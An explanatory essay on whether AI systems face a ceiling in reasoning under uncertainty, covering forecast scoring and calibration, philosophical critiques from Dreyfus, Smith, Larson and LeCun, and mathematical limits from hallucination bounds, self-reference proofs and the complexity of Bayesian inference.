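# Is there a ceiling on how well AI systems reason under uncertainty?

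## What the question means and how the skill is measured

Reasoning under uncertainty means forming beliefs, predictions or decisions when the available information does not settle the answer. For example, a doctor may have to decide whether to give antibiotics to a patient with a high fever. If the cause is bacterial, antibiotics will help and waiting could be dangerous, but they won't help against a virus and may upset the patient's stomach. A laboratory culture takes two days, and the doctor has to decide before then. Even a very good doctor will sometimes make a sensible choice that turns out to be wrong.

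People now give similar problems to large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. These models learn from huge amounts of text to predict what comes next, and people ask them for diagnoses, election odds and business advice. Researchers disagree about whether there is a level of skill that such systems cannot pass, however much their makers improve them. Some of that disagreement is about evidence, but much of it is about what "uncertainty" and "ceiling" mean and how to tell a good guess from a lucky one.

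### Chance, missing knowledge and unknown possibilities

Part of the doctor's uncertainty is due to chance. Two patients with the same infection and the same treatment may fare differently. Statisticians call this aleatoric uncertainty, from the Latin word for dice, and more information does not reduce it. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026), a survey, gives the example of a fair coin, which a language model cannot predict with more than 50% accuracy however much training data or context it has. Another part is epistemic uncertainty, or missing knowledge. For example, the doctor may not know whether there are bacteria in the patient's blood, but a laboratory can find out.

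The boundary between the two depends on what the observer knows. A coin toss looks like pure chance, but someone who knew the full physical state of the coin could call it with better than even odds. *Extending Epistemic Uncertainty Beyond Parameters Would Assist in Designing Reliable LLMs* (2025) concludes that the distinction is only clear within a particular model of the situation. In *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit* (1921), the economist Frank Knight illustrated the same difficulty with two men who have to bet on the next ball drawn from an urn. One knows only that the urn holds red and black balls, so he must treat red as an even chance. The other knows that there are three red balls for every black one, so he puts red at 75%. Taken to its conclusion, this reasoning eliminates probability altogether, since identical dice thrown in an identical way should land identically. Knight rejected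 that result and held that games of chance contain some real indeterminacy.

Irreducible error, the error that remains for the best possible predictor, always depends on the information that predictor has.

Another kind of uncertainty fits neither description. Knight observed that we can calculate the odds of a fair die, and that although we can't calculate the odds that a building will burn, an insurer can estimate them by counting fires among similar buildings. A manufacturer thinking of enlarging his factory can do neither, because too few cases resemble his. He may know the possible outcomes (the new plant is profitable or it is not), but he can't measure their probabilities. He has to make an estimate, and in Knight's view his confidence in it matters as much for what he does next as the estimate itself. Knight added that these differences are matters of degree, and that a case with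 no basis of comparison at all probably never occurs.

Later writers also considered situations in which even the list of possible outcomes is incomplete. In *Psychological AI*, the psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer (2023) takes the terms "small world" and "large world" from the statistician Leonard Savage. In a small world, such as a lottery, the decision-maker knows every future state and every consequence. In a large world, the list has gaps or changes in unexpected ways. *Ambiguity aversion, modern Bayesianism and small worlds* cites the economist Ken Binmore's definition of a small world as one in which somebody has foreseen and assessed every potential surprise beforehand. Savage thought it ridiculous to apply his own theory of rational choice outside small worlds, even to something as ordinary as planning a picnic.

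Google Flu Trends shows how forecasts can fail in a large world. The program estimated flu-related visits to doctors from Google searches, and its engineers trained it on data from 2003 to 2007, when flu came in winter. Swine flu arrived in the spring of 2009, and for months the program's estimates were too low. After the engineers added variables, the estimates were too high in 100 of the 108 weeks from August 2011 to September 2013. Gigerenzer reports that a rule that repeats the latest week's figure had an average error of 9% between 2007 and 2015, compared with 20% for Google's program. In a later comparison that he also describes, however, a neural network did better than the rule at forecasting three to four weeks ahead.

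Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci (2025), in *Position*, reviewed attempts to separate how much of an AI system's uncertainty is due to chance and how much to ignorance. They found that the standard definitions contradict one another even in toy cases. Suppose a learner knows that a coin either always lands heads or always lands tails, but not which. One definition puts its ignorance at the maximum because the two remaining hypotheses disagree completely, while another puts it close to zero because only two hypotheses are left. The two kinds of uncertainty can also be hard to separate in practice. In one set of experiments that they cite, estimates of the two had rank correlations between 0.8 and 0.999, where 1 would mean that both put the cases in exactly the same order.

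### Scoring a forecast

A single outcome is weak evidence of a forecaster's skill, whatever the source of the uncertainty, so researchers grade forecasters over many questions. They usually use the Brier score, which Glenn Brier proposed in 1950 for weather forecasts. The score for one question is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. A forecaster's overall score is the average over all questions, and lower is better. A forecast of 80% scores (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 if the event happens and (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64 if it does not. A forecast of 50% scores 0.25 either way.

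Now suppose that the event has a true chance q. The forecaster's expected score is

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = q(1 − q) + (p − q)².

The forecaster controls only the second term on the right, which vanishes when p equals q. For an event with a true chance of 70%, the best expected score for any forecaster with the same information is therefore 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21, which is close to the 0.25 earned by a forecast of 50%. Overconfidence makes the score worse. A forecast of 90% on the same event also has an expected score of 0.25, and a forecast of 100% has 0.30. People use this rule because forecasters get their best expected score by reporting the probability they believe.

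A Brier score is hard to interpret without knowing which questions were asked. If each event has a 5% chance of happening, a forecaster who says 5% every time will average about 0.05 without knowing anything specific about any of them.

### Calibrated and useless

The score splits into three parts:

Brier score = calibration error − resolution + uncertainty of the events.

Calibration is agreement between stated probabilities and frequencies, so 70% of the events that a calibrated forecaster calls 70% likely happen. To measure calibration error, forecasts are grouped by their stated probability. The error is the squared gap between each group's probability and the share of its events that happened, averaged over all forecasts. Resolution measures how well the forecaster separates events that happen from events that do not. It is the squared gap between the share of events that happened in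 each group and the share that happened overall, again averaged over all forecasts, so it is zero for a forecaster who gives every event the same probability. The uncertainty term depends only on the events and equals s(1 − s), where s is the share of them that happens.

In a hypothetical example, three doctors each estimate the probability of bacterial infection for every one of 100 feverish patients, 30 of whom turn out to have one.

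| Doctor | Forecasts | Calibration error | Resolution | Uncertainty | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30% for all 100 | 0 | 0 | 0.21 | 0.21 |
| B | 50% for fifty patients (25 infected), 10% for the other fifty (5 infected) | 0 | 0.04 | 0.21 | 0.17 |
| C | 80% for B's first fifty, 10% for the rest | 0.045 | 0.04 | 0.21 | 0.215 |

Doctor A is perfectly calibrated, but A's forecasts are useless because they give no reason to treat one patient differently from another. Doctor C has the worst score of the three, yet sorts the patients exactly as well as B does. A colleague who noticed C's habit could correct the forecasts by reading every "80%" as "50%", but no such correction would make A's forecasts useful. Neither a poor score nor good calibration is therefore enough to show whether a forecaster can tell patients apart.

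The same trick works for language models. *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models* (Matta, Naphade and Zou, 2026) shows that a program has zero calibration error if it attaches the same confidence to every answer, equal to the model's overall accuracy. The paper also points out that calibration depends on the set of questions as well as the forecaster. If only the questions that a model got wrong are kept, confidence that was right on average becomes too high on all of them. That selection is extreme because it uses the answers, but sorting questions by topic or difficulty can expose the same problem.

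### Four things a ceiling could be

A fixed ceiling is a level of skill that a kind of system cannot pass however much people train or improve it. A plateau is a period in which measured performance stops rising, whatever the cause and whether or not it lasts. Anyone can see a plateau on a chart, whereas a ceiling is a claim about systems that nobody has built yet. (With the Brier score the picture is upside down, and a ceiling on skill appears as a floor under the score.)

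Suppose a hospital uses a language model in Doctor B's place, and the model's score stays at 0.17 for a year through several new versions. This plateau has at least four possible explanations.

The limit may lie in the model itself. Kirchhof and colleagues give the example of fitting a straight line to data that follow a curve. No straight line fits, so more data will not help. Some statisticians call the remaining error irreducible because no straight line can remove it, while others call it reducible because a better family of models can. Much of the argument about ceilings in AI is the same disagreement about language models.

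The limit may instead come from training. The design could support better forecasts, but the system learned from too few cases or from a reward that favoured confident answers. Doctor C has this kind of problem, which different training would fix without any change to the design.

The task can impose a limit too. If the symptoms leave B's first fifty patients at even odds, and the others at 10%, no forecaster can expect to beat 0.17 from those symptoms alone. More information can change the limit. If the doctors had a quick blood test that split the first fifty into 25 patients at 80% and 25 at 20%, the best expected score would drop to 0.125. Similarly, a vague request looks ambiguous to a chatbot that has to answer at once, but, as Kirchhof and colleagues note, one that can ask what the user meant may clear the ambiguity up.

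Finally, an apparent ceiling may come from the test itself. If an exam's answer key is wrong on one question in ten, a perfect candidate will score only 90%. Matta and colleagues found a subtler case when they checked whether a language model's confidence obeys the laws of probability. Their questions took two steps, such as finding out who directed a film and then where that person was born. Confidence in the whole answer should never exceed confidence in the second step alone once the first answer is given. Confidence scores elicited directly from the model broke this rule on only 4.9% of questions. When the researchers instead asked each question 16 times and measured confidence by how often the answers agreed, the rule was broken on 31.0%. The direct scores had looked consistent because nearly all of them were close to certainty, which left hardly any room for a violation to show. The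 higher figure is evidence of inconsistent beliefs only if the spread of the model's repeated answers reflects what it believes, which the researchers state as an assumption.

A simple yes or no to "has AI hit a ceiling?" is therefore ambiguous. If the hospital's model is stuck at 0.17 because of the task, it has already extracted all the useful information from the symptoms, and a human expert with the same notes would be stuck there too. If the limit comes from the machine, there is reason to build a different system. The scores alone don't show which explanation is right, but researchers can investigate by changing the design, retraining the system, supplying more information or repairing the test, and then checking whether the score changes. A plateau that survives all of these begins to look like a ceiling, although researchers may not have tried the right change.

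A single answer also combines skills that need to be measured in different ways. The Brier score works when someone can write down a question in advance and later mark it yes or no. Knight's manufacturer faces a choice that will not recur in the same form, and in a large world the event that matters may be one that nobody thought to ask about. The Brier score also cannot measure judgement, meaning the ability to decide well in a particular case when no rule or answer key settles it.

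### Five views

There are five main views on whether such a ceiling exists. The first is that judgement needs something that learning from data does not supply, so systems of the present kind will stop short of it. The second is that mathematical proofs about learning and computation set a limit that no engineering can remove. The third is that chance and missing information limit people and machines alike. The fourth is that ability rises by degrees as models, training and tools improve, and that a plateau usually reflects the current methods. The fifth is that there is no single level to argue about, because each model is strong in some kinds of uncertain reasoning and weak in others.

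## The view that judgement needs more than learning from data

Some critics of AI think that good judgement depends on something like what philosophers call tacit knowledge, which people use without being able to put it fully into words. An experienced doctor, for example, may sense that a feverish patient is seriously ill before being able to say why. These critics think a system can't learn this kind of knowledge from data alone, but they disagree about what exactly is missing and whether all machines lack it or only language models.

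### Skill without rules

From the 1960s, the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus argued against researchers' attempts to build intelligent machines using programs that applied explicit rules to a store of explicit facts. In *What Computers Still Can't Do*, Dreyfus (1992) drew on his brother Stuart's account of how people become skilled. A beginner at chess follows rules, such as adding up the value of the pieces. With experience, a player starts to see what matters in a position, and a grandmaster sees the right move almost immediately. Dreyfus found no reason to think that the grandmaster still applies the beginner's rules unconsciously.

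Adding more facts doesn't help, because someone still has to decide which ones matter. Dreyfus imagined a baseball manager with a computer full of statistics who must choose between two batters. The second batter has a lower average than the first. He does better in day games, like this one, but worse against left-handed pitchers, like today's. To choose among these facts, a program would have to identify what kind of situation it faces, which already requires a sense of what is relevant. Dreyfus thought that only experience gives a manager that sense.

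This argument is strong against programs made of rules but much weaker against language models, because engineers do not write rules for how a language model should judge a situation. They adjust billions of numbers inside the model until it predicts text better, and the result may be a skill that nobody can put into words. Dreyfus saw this difference and welcomed neural networks, the family of learning programs that includes language models. He cited NETtalk, a network that learned to read printed text aloud. When researchers trained it repeatedly from different starting points, they found no consistent set of features behind its correct answers. Dreyfus took this as support for the idea that a skill does not require a theory of the subject. Sharkey, a later critic, thinks Dreyfus was too receptive to neural networks.

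Dreyfus doubted that networks would generalise from their examples as people do. He told a possibly apocryphal story about an army project to detect tanks hidden in a forest. The network sorted the first photographs well but failed on new ones. Somebody then noticed that the original pictures with tanks were taken on a sunny day and those without on a cloudy day, so the network had learned to detect shadows. He also pointed out that people choose the training examples, and that after a shock such as the 1973 oil crisis even they may not know the right answers.

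Reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error from rewards, removes the need for a teacher. Dreyfus reported that one program had learned backgammon by playing against itself and reached the level of a good tournament player. But he thought human-like skill would also require a program to respond sensibly to situations it had not met in training and to actively search for relevant information. Neither seemed achievable to him with the knowledge of the time.

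Some of that doubt now looks mistaken. Chess programs easily beat the grandmasters whose intuition Dreyfus described, although chess has fixed rules and a clear winner. But Google Flu Trends failed in much the way he feared when flu arrived in an unfamiliar season. Researchers can measure how far a system's learning carries over to new situations, and the result may differ between systems. Dreyfus did not claim to have proved his case, and he wrote that nobody had shown even rule-based AI to be impossible.

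### Having something at stake

Brian Cantwell Smith, a philosopher and computer scientist, has a different explanation of what is missing. In *Reckoning and Judgment*, he calls the kind of calculation that computers do well "reckoning". He reserves "judgment" for dispassionate thought that rests on ethical commitment and responsible action and that suits the situation. On his account, someone who judges knows that a description can differ from the thing it describes, can tell what is possible from what is not, and cares about getting it right. A system can calculate very well without any of this, because it has no stake in whether its representations match the world. Philosophy Now's review of the book, *The Promise of Artificial Intelligence by Brian Cantwell Smith*, explains that he therefore does not think the barrier is a lack of computing power.

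If a language model estimated the chance of bacterial infection as accurately as the best doctor over thousands of patients, Smith could still deny that it exercises judgement, because it doesn't care whether the patients live. Its Brier score would be the same whether or not he is right. His distinction therefore implies a ceiling on forecasting skill only if caring about the outcome makes people more accurate. It might, since a worried doctor may repeat a test that gave a strange result or notice that everyone has been asking the wrong question. But an engineer can build a program that repeats such tests, and researchers can measure whether it does so when it should.

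People often fall short of Smith's standard too. A hospital choosing between a doctor and a program would need to know how often each makes mistakes and how much harm those mistakes cause, and the doctor's capacity for judgement would not answer either question. Smith's distinction between judgement and calculation has more to do with responsibility. He thinks that until machines can judge, people should use them only where they are willing to take responsibility for every step of the calculation.

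Dreyfus made a stronger claim, that a lack of lived experience affects performance. One of his examples, "Mary saw a dog in the window. She wanted it," came from Douglas Lenat, who was building a huge database of common sense. Readers take "it" to mean the dog, but if Mary had smashed it, they would take it to mean the window. Dreyfus suggested that we understand such a sentence partly by imagining how we would feel in Mary's place. He may have been right about people, but current language models routinely handle sentences like this without lived experience. People have written enough about wanting dogs and smashing windows for a model to learn the pattern from text. Lived experience may still matter where people rarely write down what they know, such as how a sick patient's skin feels to the touch.

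### Explanations that nobody has written down

Doctors also think of possibilities that are not in the patient's notes. The philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce called guessing at an explanation that would, if true, account for a puzzling fact "abduction". Deduction works out what follows from given assumptions, and induction generalises from examples. In *The Myth of Artificial Intelligence* (2021), the computer scientist Erik Larson argued that ordinary understanding depends on abduction, that machine learning is a form of induction, and that more induction will not produce abduction. He concluded that present methods do not lead to general intelligence, because nobody knows how to program abduction.

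The weak step in Larson's argument is inferring what a system can do from how it learns. Training on examples might produce a program that proposes explanations, and a language model will certainly list candidates if someone asks what could cause a fever and a rash. A defender of Larson can reply that doctors wrote those candidates down long ago, so the dispute is about whether a model can find an explanation that is not already in its training data.

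Felin and Holweg (2024), in *Theory Is All You Need*, argue that a language model can't produce new knowledge, except by a fluke. They reason that it learns from what people have already written and treats as true whatever those texts repeat most often. A system that matches its beliefs to existing data will reject ideas that the data do not yet support, but new knowledge often begins with such ideas. People who believe them form a theory of causes and use it to choose experiments, which supply the missing evidence. Felin and Holweg call this gap between belief and evidence a "data-belief asymmetry".

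They imagine a language model in 1633 that has learned from everything written up to then. It would reject Galileo's claim that the earth moves round the sun, because most of its texts would support the views of Aristotle and Ptolemy. It would be more likely to endorse astrology, which the eminent astronomer Tycho Brahe had promoted.

Powered flight is their main example. In 1888 the scientist Joseph LeConte pointed out that no flying bird weighed more than 50 pounds, and concluded that people could not fly. Lord Kelvin also thought human flight was impossible. The aviation pioneer Otto Lilienthal died during a flight attempt in 1896, and Samuel Langley's attempt failed nine weeks before the Wright brothers succeeded in 1903. Wilbur Wright had written to the engineer Octave Chanute in 1900 that he was "afflicted with the belief that flight is possible". The brothers studied how birds position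 their wings in a turn, whereas LeConte had looked at their weight. They divided the task into three problems (lift, propulsion and steering) and built a wind tunnel to test wing shapes.

The story does not quite show that the brothers were right to believe against the evidence. Someone who gave flight only a 5% chance might still have tried it. If the attempt cost $1,000 and success was worth $100,000, the expected return would be $5,000. Felin and Holweg measure the strength of a belief by how willing a person is to act on it, which mixes up how likely success is with how much it is worth. The brothers also grew more confident as they examined the mechanics of flight, so part of their advantage over LeConte was better data. Still, someone who thought the odds were poor might never have studied the problem so closely.

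Felin and Holweg acknowledge that they picked a case in which the outsiders were right, and that it is hard to tell in advance which beliefs are delusions and which are ahead of their time. A forecaster who gave every project based on such beliefs a high chance of success would have a very poor Brier score.

Felin and Holweg's claim that a model takes the most frequent statement as true fits systems that learn only to predict text. Developers now also train models with rewards from automatic tests, such as proof checkers. A correct answer then earns the reward however rare it is in the training texts. Felin and Holweg also wrote that a language model cannot solve new problems. According to Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026), a general-purpose reasoning model from OpenAI solved a famous open problem in mathematics in May 2026. The essay's author, John Pavlus,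 thinks it is far from settled what such systems do when they "reason", but the result is hard to reconcile with the idea that they only restate what people have written.

Mathematics is a favourable case for AI because a program can check a proof without a physical experiment, whereas the Wright brothers needed a wind tunnel to test their wing designs. A model connected to laboratory equipment could also gather new data, but it would still have to choose which experiments were worth running.

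### The narrower claim about language models

Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, thinks the limit applies to language models rather than to all machines. In an April lecture described by Brown University (2026), he dismissed the idea that language models would reach human-level intelligence. His company, AMI Labs, aims to build AI that can reason and plan at a human level, according to Built In's *Yann LeCun Thinks We’re Building AI All Wrong*. He wants to build "world models" instead, which would learn from video, sound and other sensor data to predict what happens after an action. A machine could then use those predictions to plan.

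He repeated the claim at a conference that summer, saying that language models can pass the bar exam and write code but are essentially useless with signals from video or industrial sensors, according to French Tech Journal's *LeCun at RAISE* (2026). In his view, this is why there are still no domestic robots and no cars that can drive themselves everywhere. He told Gamble in *AI for the Real World* that language models are useful but would not lead to human-level intelligence. He has a commercial interest in the question, since AMI Labs has raised over $1 billion to pursue the alternative.

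Part of LeCun's argument is that the senses supply a great deal of data. IBM's *Tech leaders eye world models as link to smarter AI* quotes his estimate that a four-year-old has seen as much data as the biggest language model. For blind children, he says, the data come through touch. Felin and Holweg also compare children with language models, but they count words. By their figures, a child hears about 36.5 million words in five years, while the latest models of early 2024 learned from some 13 trillion tokens, each roughly a word. They conclude that the human mind must add something to its data. If LeCun is right, the child already had plenty of data, and a machine could learn from the same kind.

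The lack of such robots and cars is weak evidence against language models in particular. Self-driving cars already learn from cameras and other sensors and still fall short of the level LeCun describes, so training on text cannot be the whole explanation. His argument also applies more to some kinds of uncertainty than to others. A robot carrying a glass across a kitchen has to predict physical events that people seldom describe in writing, whereas an election forecaster works mostly from polls, news reports and past results. LeCun could be right about robots even if there is no limit on how well AI systems can make that sort of forecast.

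### A forecaster changes his mind

The forecaster who writes the newsletter Telling the Future wrote in 2025 that the best language models could not compete with the best human forecasters on social and political questions. He doubted that models could produce insights close to the frontier of human knowledge, but withdrew that objection in August 2026 because of their success with open mathematical problems (Telling the Future, 2026).

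He also now thinks that tacit, hard-to-quantify judgement matters less in forecasting than he used to believe. He still thinks language models generally have worse judgement than people, because they lack the sense of how things tend to go that comes from living. But human forecasters often rely on tacit judgement because a full analysis would take too long, and an AI agent can do in half an hour the research that would take him a week. For one tournament question, an agent read Ethiopian election results in Amharic from official PDFs, and for another it followed Vatican newsletters for news of the Pope's travel plans.

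He works with Preseen, the AI forecasting company whose agent appears in both examples, so he has seen such systems closely but also has an interest in their success. He acknowledges that these systems are sometimes overconfident, misapply probability and miss connections that other forecasters would make. He also compares their recent tournament results to exhibition matches rather than strict head-to-head tests.

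He argues that research can take the place of tacit knowledge, even if the machine never acquires any. That works best where records exist and somebody has already written a clear question. Knight's manufacturer, who has few comparable cases to look up, would gain less from a faster search. The forecaster thinks using forecasts may be harder than making them, because decision-makers need to know why an outcome is likely and what would change the odds. He expects AI to help with that too, since it can answer detailed questions about many alternatives more cheaply than a panel of people can.

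### What would count against the view

Dreyfus's doubts about neural networks can be tested. A system that kept responding sensibly as conditions changed, and looked for relevant information without being told where to look, would count against them. Smith's claim is harder to test. He limits it to AI "as currently conceived", which allows for a machine that judges, but no forecasting score could show that somebody had built one.

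LeCun's examples suggest testing whether a language model can run a household robot. But developers already combine text with images and other data, so if such a system succeeded, people could still disagree about whether it was a language model or the kind of system he recommended.

Felin and Holweg point to ARC, a set of puzzles that the AI researcher François Chollet introduced in 2019 to test whether AI can solve unfamiliar problems. He designed the puzzles so that memorised answers would not help. Later reasoning models score highly on the original version. This counts against Felin and Holweg's description of language models as systems that only repeat what they have memorised, though developers have had years to work on such puzzles. Felin and Holweg had already allowed that future AI might reproduce the kind of reasoning they consider human. They also ranked formulating problems above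 solving them, and ARC supplies the problems.

Researchers could test that higher ability with a version of the 1633 thought experiment. They could train a model only on texts from before 1899, give it the records of failed flights and the observations of birds, and ask what to try next. If it identified lift, propulsion and steering as the problems to solve, and proposed useful experiments on them, the result would cast serious doubt on both Larson's argument and that of Felin and Holweg. The researchers would also have to ask it about projects of the period that failed, because a model that encouraged every inventor would support the Wright brothers without having judged their project well.

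## The view that mathematics sets a limit

A mathematical proof could establish the kind of limit that Dreyfus and Larson argued for. If a theorem shows that no system of a certain kind can do some task, no amount of training will enable a system of that kind to do it. Mathematicians and computer scientists have proved several theorems that seem to limit AI in this way. How much these theorems limit real systems depends on their assumptions.

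### Facts that appear only once

Language models sometimes state plausible falsehoods, which researchers call hallucination. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2024) proves that models calibrated in a certain sense must do this even if their training text contains no mistakes. The theorem concerns arbitrary facts, which can't be worked out from other facts. One of the paper's examples is that a woman had a tuna sandwich at a particular restaurant last Tuesday. Arithmetic is not arbitrary in this sense, because a model can learn the rules that make a sum correct.

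The proof assumes an ideal world in which each training document states at most one arbitrary fact, every such statement is true, and the documents are independent samples from a source that never changes. It also assumes that plausible false statements vastly outnumber true ones and that the model generates text without a prompt. In the simplest version of the theorem, all the statements missing from the training text are equally likely to be true, so the model cannot tell which are true.

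The model must also be calibrated in Kalai and Vempala's sense, which differs from the sense used for forecasters. If we group statements by how often the model produces them, the statements in each group must appear, on average, as often in real text. Training pushes models towards this, because a model that produces some group of statements too often would predict text better if it produced them less.

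Now suppose the training text consists of 100 million posts, and 20 million of them state a fact that no other post mentions. If we removed one post at random, there would be a 20% chance that its fact appeared nowhere in the rest. The same reasoning applies approximately to a new post, so about 20% of new posts will state facts that the model has never seen. Statisticians call this the Good–Turing estimate. At least about 20% of a calibrated model's output must therefore be statements that weren't in its training text. The model has no way to distinguish the true ones, and almost all possible statements of this kind are false, so nearly all the ones it makes up will be false.

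In symbols, with a probability of at least 99%,

H ≥ M − C − 300(F/W) − 7/√n.

Here H is the share of the model's output that is false, and M is the share of training documents whose fact appears in no other document. C measures how far the model is from calibrated, from 0 to 1. F and W are the numbers of true facts and plausible falsehoods, and n is the number of training documents. In the example, M is 0.20 and n is 100 million. If the model is perfectly calibrated and there are a million plausible falsehoods for every fact, the last two terms are 0.0003 and 0.0007, so at least 19.9% of the output is false.

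The formula is much weaker when there are few ways to be wrong. A birthday has only 364 wrong dates, which makes the third term about 0.82 and pushes the bound below zero. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) proved a tighter bound that also covers models answering questions. If there are a billion training examples and 20% of them give a birthday that appears only once, their formula implies a calibrated model will be wrong at least 19% of the time. This assumes people ask about birthdays in the same proportions as the training text mentions them.

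*Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration* (2025) supports the connection with simulations in which the rate of false statements rose roughly in line with the share of facts that appeared only once in the training data. When the researchers deliberately made a model less calibrated by giving extra weight to about 6% of its training examples, the rate fell by half in some cases.

### How a model can escape the bound

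Kalai and Vempala warn against concluding that hallucination is inevitable. A model can avoid false statements by saying "I don't know". Kalai and colleagues describe a simple program that never states a falsehood. It has a calculator and a database of answers to a fixed set of questions, and it says "I don't know" to any question it can't answer with them.

The theorem still holds for such a program, but it sets no useful limit. Ordinary text does not consist mostly of people saying "I don't know", so the program is badly calibrated in Kalai and Vempala's sense. This makes C large, and in the example with the posts, the bound is zero once C reaches 0.20. The program could still be perfectly calibrated as a forecaster. For example, if asked for a stranger's birthday, it could correctly say that each date has about a 1 in 365 chance.

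Adding examples of "I don't know" to the training text is not enough, because the bound in the 2025 theorem holds even with such examples. A model that only imitates the text will produce "I don't know" about as often as the phrase appears there, rather than whenever it lacks the answer. Developers need to train the model further, rewarding it for abstaining when it lacks the answer, but many of the tests they use reward guessing. A model that declines every hard question is also no help with any of them. Looking up the missing fact avoids this problem if someone has recorded it.

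The theorem does not explain every false statement. Language models have often invented academic references, for example. Most real references appear in many places, so Kalai and Vempala see no statistical reason why models must get them wrong. They suggest that a model may lack the capacity to store so many details. That would be a limit of a particular model, and a larger model or a database might remove it.

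Kalai and colleagues also describe a ceiling that disappeared when the design of language models changed. Trigram models, an older kind, predicted each word from the previous two. The right endings for "She lost it and was completely out of" and "He lost it and was completely out of" are "her mind" and "his mind". A trigram model uses only "out of" to predict the next word in both cases, so it must be wrong at least half the time on average, however much text it learns from. A model that can use the whole sentence does not have this problem.

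### A program that contains its own judge

Other limits come from logic. Panigrahy and Sharan (2025), in *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-level Reasoning*, proved that no AI system can be accurate, trusted and a human-level reasoner all at once. (The paper appeared in 2026 at FORC, a conference on responsible computing.) The result depends on what they mean by each term:

- A system is accurate if it never makes a false claim. It may abstain whenever it likes.
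- A system is trusted if some group of people assume that it is accurate, whether or not they are right.
- A system is a human-level reasoner if it has some chance of solving every problem for which a human has a provably correct solution.

The main example is deciding whether a computer program always stops. Suppose that an AI system, A, can answer "yes", "no" or "don't know". Someone then writes a program, G, that runs a copy of A on G's own code. G goes into an endless loop if A answers "yes" and stops immediately if A gives any other answer.

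If A answered that G stops, G would run for ever and the answer would be false. If A is accurate, it therefore never gives that answer, and so G stops. Anyone who trusts A can follow this reasoning and prove that G stops, but A cannot say so without making it false. By the paper's definition, A is not a human-level reasoner.

This version of the argument assumes that A always finishes and gives the same answer to the same question. The full proof needs neither assumption. There, G takes as input a program and a record of A's run on that program, so it can check the record without waiting for A to finish. Developers could train a new version of A to give the right answer about G, but someone could then write another program that contains the new version.

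The proof resembles two from the 1930s, Kurt Gödel's proof that some mathematical truths can't be proved within a given system and Alan Turing's proof that no program can decide for every program whether it stops. The philosopher John Lucas and the physicist Roger Penrose later argued from Gödel's theorem that human minds can do things that no machine can. A common objection is that people can't be certain their own reasoning is sound. Panigrahy and Sharan do not endorse the Lucas–Penrose argument and say their own claim is narrower because it applies only to systems that are accurate and trusted.

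The human has an advantage in the proof because they are not A. A different AI system that assumed A was accurate could use the same proof to show that G stops. People can also be in A's position. Suppose we ask Jones, "Will you answer 'no' to this question?" He is wrong whether he says "yes" or "no". If he stays silent, the correct answer is "no", and everyone except Jones can say so. This does not show that Jones reasons less well than everyone else.

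The human's proof also depends on justified trust in A. Someone unsure that A is accurate can prove only that G stops *if* A is accurate. If A is inaccurate, a person who trusts it may "prove" something false.

Panigrahy and Sharan acknowledge that a system might have all three properties under looser definitions and still be useful in many practical applications. Under their strict definitions, a doctor who was wrong once in a million cases would not count as accurate, and a system that solved every problem except one could fail to count as a human-level reasoner. If "human-level" meant solving as many real problems as a good engineer does, failing on G would hardly matter.

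Some looser definitions are still not enough, however. Panigrahy and Sharan also consider systems whose answers vary between runs. They call such a system calibrated if the share of runs in which it answers "halts" is within 25 percentage points of the program's actual chance of halting. So if the system says "halts" 70% of the time, the program must halt with a probability between 45% and 95%. A matching rule applies to "does not halt", and the system is always allowed to abstain. For any calibrated system that always finishes, they construct a program that has at least a 99% chance of halting but on which the system must abstain every time.

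### Working out the odds

G's behaviour follows from its code, so it is not uncertain in the way a patient's illness is. A third difficulty is that even someone who has all the relevant probabilities may be unable to combine them in a reasonable time.

Bayesian inference means updating a probability on evidence, and it is easy when the evidence is a single test. Suppose that 30 of 100 feverish patients have a bacterial infection, and that a test is positive for 80% of infected patients and 10% of the others. It will be positive for 24 infected patients and 7 others, so a patient with a positive test has about a 77% chance of infection (24/31).

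With many diseases, symptoms and tests, the calculation gets much bigger. Computer scientists often represent such a problem as a Bayesian network, a diagram in which arrows run from each variable to those that directly depend on it. Each variable has a table of its probabilities for every combination of values of the variables that point to it. Multiplying the matching entry from each table gives the probability of one complete description of the patient. But to find the chance of infection, a program may have to add the probabilities of all the descriptions that fit the evidence. Thirty yes-or-no variables have over a billion combinations, and each additional one doubles the number.

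A clever program can avoid many of these sums, but probably not in every network. Gregory Cooper proved in 1990 that exact inference is "NP-hard", which means it is at least as hard as every problem whose solutions a computer can check quickly (Huggins, 2013, *Complexity of Inference in Bayesian Networks*). Nobody has found a fast method that works for all such problems. Most computer scientists think there isn't one, but this is unproven.

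Cooper's result holds because a Bayesian network can represent a logic puzzle. Suppose a host has 30 possible guests and a list of rules, such as "invite at least one of Ann, Bob and Carol" and "don't invite Bob, Dan and Eve together". We can build a network in which a separate fair coin flip determines whether each guest is invited. Each rule has a variable that is true if the invitations obey it, and a final variable is true if they obey all the rules. The chance that the final variable is true equals the number of acceptable guest lists divided by the number of possible lists. Calculating this chance therefore also shows whether any acceptable list exists, and puzzles of this kind are NP-hard.

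Paul Dagum and Michael Luby proved in 1993 that approximate inference is NP-hard too, so the problem remains even though people rarely need exact odds. An estimate guaranteed to be within a factor of two of the true chance must be zero if that chance is zero, and above zero otherwise, so it is enough to tell whether an acceptable guest list exists.

Allowing the estimate to be off by a fixed number of percentage points doesn't help. Suppose the program estimates the chance that Ann is invited, given that the list obeys all the rules, and its error is always less than 50 points. If the estimate is above 50%, some acceptable list must include Ann, so the host invites her. Otherwise, some acceptable list leaves her out, so the host does too. The host then keeps that choice, asks about Bob, and continues through the guests, ending with an acceptable list if there is one. Most experts believe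 a conjecture that implies the same difficulty for programs that use random numbers and are only probably right.

The dinner party is hard because its rules are rigid. Once the host has chosen the guests, each rule is satisfied with probability 0 or 1. Dagum and Luby (1997), in *An Optimal Approximation Algorithm for Bayesian Inference*, proved that a program can approximate the odds efficiently if the network contains no such extreme conditional probabilities. Huggins concludes that nearly deterministic variables, rather than randomness, make the problem hard. If most diseases only make their symptoms somewhat more likely, the doctor's problem may be easier than the host's, even though it seems more uncertain.

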